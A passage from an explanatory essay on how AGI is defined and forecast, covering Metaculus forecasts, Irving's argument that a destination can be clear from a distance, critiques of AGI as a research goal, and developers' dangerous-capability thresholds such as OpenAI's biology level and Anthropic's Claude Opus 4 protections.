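The other question supports this reading. From October 2025 to July 2026, the forecast date for the first general AI system moved eight months earlier, while the date for the weak version moved ten months later. A general slowdown should have delayed both. The date for the weak version may depend partly on whether anyone chooses to run a set of tests from 2020 on a single system, which has little to do with what AI can do.

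By late October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI had moved back by almost a year. Forecasters also put about a quarter of the probability on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some may have thought an existing system met the criteria, while others may not have updated an old forecast. Either way, the median date is a poor gauge of progress unless the reader also knows the question's rules.

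The crowd expects the first general AI system about twenty years earlier than the expert panel does, even though the crowd's definition requires a robot and the panel's leaves out physical work. The panel's definition is much more demanding in other ways, since the system must beat strong professionals in every office job. The gap therefore reflects differences in both definitions and expectations.

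### Clear from a distance

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued in June 2026 that this disagreement doesn't make AGI an empty concept, as some people take it to. In his view, a destination can be clear from far away and become vague as one approaches. People driving from Scotland to London know where they are going, even if they later disagree about whether they have arrived when they cross the ring road, reach the first suburb or see the Thames.

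On this view, disagreement should grow as AI improves, but people should still agree about systems far from the boundary. That is roughly what has happened. The participants in the *Nature* exchange disagree about the best current models, but none of them thinks a calculator has general intelligence. ARC Prize shows a similar uncertainty when it calls Astra's results meaningful progress but declines to call the model AGI.

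Irving's argument shows that disagreement can grow even if AGI is a real endpoint. It can't show that AI is close to AGI, because people would also disagree if the concept were confused, or if systems had become impressive without coming near general intelligence. We would learn more by asking people on both sides to describe a system they would all accept as AGI. Even then, agreement would not be complete, because Maudlin would reject any description that mentioned only output.

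### Doing without AGI

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their field's guiding goal. They think the term creates an illusion of consensus among people with different aims. They also think it makes poor science easier, because claims about something so loosely defined are hard to test, and that it can make a choice about what AI should be for look like a technical matter. They want researchers to state specific goals, pursue several different ones, and let more people help choose them.

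Dropping AGI as the target would remove some of the disputes described above. Chen and Quattrociocchi could both accept that a model solves olympiad problems and forgets yesterday's conversation without having to say whether it is AGI. But some decisions depend on how broad a model's abilities are. A government that wants to know whether most office workers will need new jobs can't find out from progress on a list of separate goals unless somebody combines them, which again requires deciding how to weight them.

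AI developers already make some of their most serious decisions without a measure of general intelligence. Several companies have published policies that list dangerous capabilities and what the company will do if a model reaches them. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The company must then put safeguards in place before releasing the model.

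A threshold like this needs only an endpoint and a valid test, because nobody has to say how far away the model was the year before. A developer can also act before the test result is clear. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for weapons. It hadn't established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule this out.

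These thresholds have the same problems on a smaller scale. "Meaningful help" and "novice" both need interpretation, and a model that answers questions about viruses correctly may not help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Researchers can test that directly by giving beginners a harmless laboratory task, some with the model and some without, and comparing how many succeed. But the companies choose their own thresholds and can revise them, and a list of known dangers doesn't cover capabilities that nobody anticipated.
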